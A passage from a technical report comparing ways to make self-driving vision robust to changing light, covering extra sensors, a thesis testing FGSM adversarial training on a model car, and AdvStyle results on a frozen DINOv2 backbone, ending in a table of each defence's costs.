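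A large backbone also slows down every decision, as Mallak and Maalouf's tests showed.

### Sensors that depend less on visible light

Lidar measures distance with its own infrared pulses, so it works on an unlit road, though direct sunlight adds background noise. It can't detect the colour of a traffic light. Radar uses radio waves and measures distance and speed in darkness, glare and fog, but it gives only a rough outline of an object. Thermal cameras record heat, so a pedestrian stands out against a cool road at night but less against a sun-warmed one. *IAF-Net* also mentions event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames.

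Extra sensors are usually the most expensive option, since the team has to buy, align and calibrate them, and collect new training data. They help only if the software uses their measurements. Ford's BlueCruise combined cameras with radar, but its cruise control ignored stationary objects at highway speed. A team can check how much a combined system depends on the camera by testing it with the images blacked out.

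### Direct comparisons with adversarial training

The most direct test of adversarial training in real changing light comes from a University of Tartu master's thesis on adversarial defences for self-driving networks. Camara (2022) trained four networks to drive a small model car around an indoor track in dim light, averaging 19.6 lux. Two had standard training, and two trained on an equal mix of original images and FGSM versions of them. Each network then drove two laps in the same dim light and two in light about four times as bright, at 81.2 lux.

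| Training | Original images | Collisions: dim | Collisions: bright | Collisions: dim, attacked | Collisions: bright, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Standard | about 10,000 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Adversarial | about 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Adversarial | about 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

This is encouraging because the test involved actual driving and an actual change in light, and none of the networks had trained in the brighter light. Doubling the number of original images hardly helped, so the benefit probably didn't come just from having more images.

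The evidence is still weak. The test compared only two networks of each kind, so the two adversarial ones would finish ahead of the other two by chance one time in six. The collisions happened in the brightest parts of the track, so nine collisions may reflect only one or two difficult spots. The test also went from dim to bright light, the opposite of driving into the night.

Camara didn't test simpler defences either, but suggests trying changes to brightness and blur next. Extra light from the same lamps brightens most of the picture by a similar factor, which is close to the change that normalisation cancels. A repeat of the experiment should include a standard network with per-image normalisation and another with random brightness changes. If they also finish without collisions, the adversary wasn't necessary.

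*Rein++* allows a comparison on real street images, because it tests AdvStyle on the same DINOv2-Large backbone as other methods. All the networks trained on clear images, and the scores are for ACDC's validation images in all four adverse conditions:

| How the backbone was trained | Without AdvStyle | With AdvStyle |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters fine-tuned | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| Backbone kept fixed | 71.5% | 71.8% |
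| Rein-G | 71.9% | – |

Freezing the backbone helped more than adding the adversary, and the adversary added only 0.3 points once the backbone was frozen. Much of AdvStyle's benefit may therefore come from limiting the damage that fine-tuning does to pre-trained features. The comparison has no separate score for night, so AdvStyle could still help more at night.

The final table lists what each defence needs. "No known test" means that no known study has compared that defence with adversarial training under different light.

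| Method | Night images | Labels | Training compute | Added time per frame | Protects against | Compared directly with adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image normalisation | None | Usual | Almost none | Negligible | Uniform changes of brightness and contrast | No known test |
| AugMix, AutoAugment | None | Usual | About 3× for AugMix; little for a published AutoAugment recipe | None | Changes like those in training | Yes, on recorded steering (Shen and colleagues) |
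| RoCA regularisation | None; optional for adaptation | Recorded paths | About half as much again | None | Motion blur; little shown for low light | No known test |
| Generated night images | Usually unlabelled ones, or a simulator | Daytime labels | Generator, plus training on more images | None | Light that the generator can reproduce | Yes, on cropped traffic signs (Robey and colleagues) |
| Low-light enhancement | Usually | Depends on the enhancer | A second network | The enhancer's running time | Dim images and some shadows | No known test |
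| Test-time adaptation | None before driving | None for adaptation | None before driving | 8–47 ms for P²-TTA | Gradual changes that last many frames | No known test |
| Large pre-trained backbone | None | Usual | 9.3 hours on one A100 for Rein-G | About 33 ms for DINO features | Many real changes, including night | Yes, with AdvStyle (*Rein++*) |
| Lidar, radar, thermal cameras | Recordings from the new sensors | For the new sensors | Retraining | Depends on the system | Darkness; glare for radar and thermal cameras | No known test |
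| Pixel-level adversarial training | None | Usual | About 8× with seven search steps | None | Small attacks and some noise | – |
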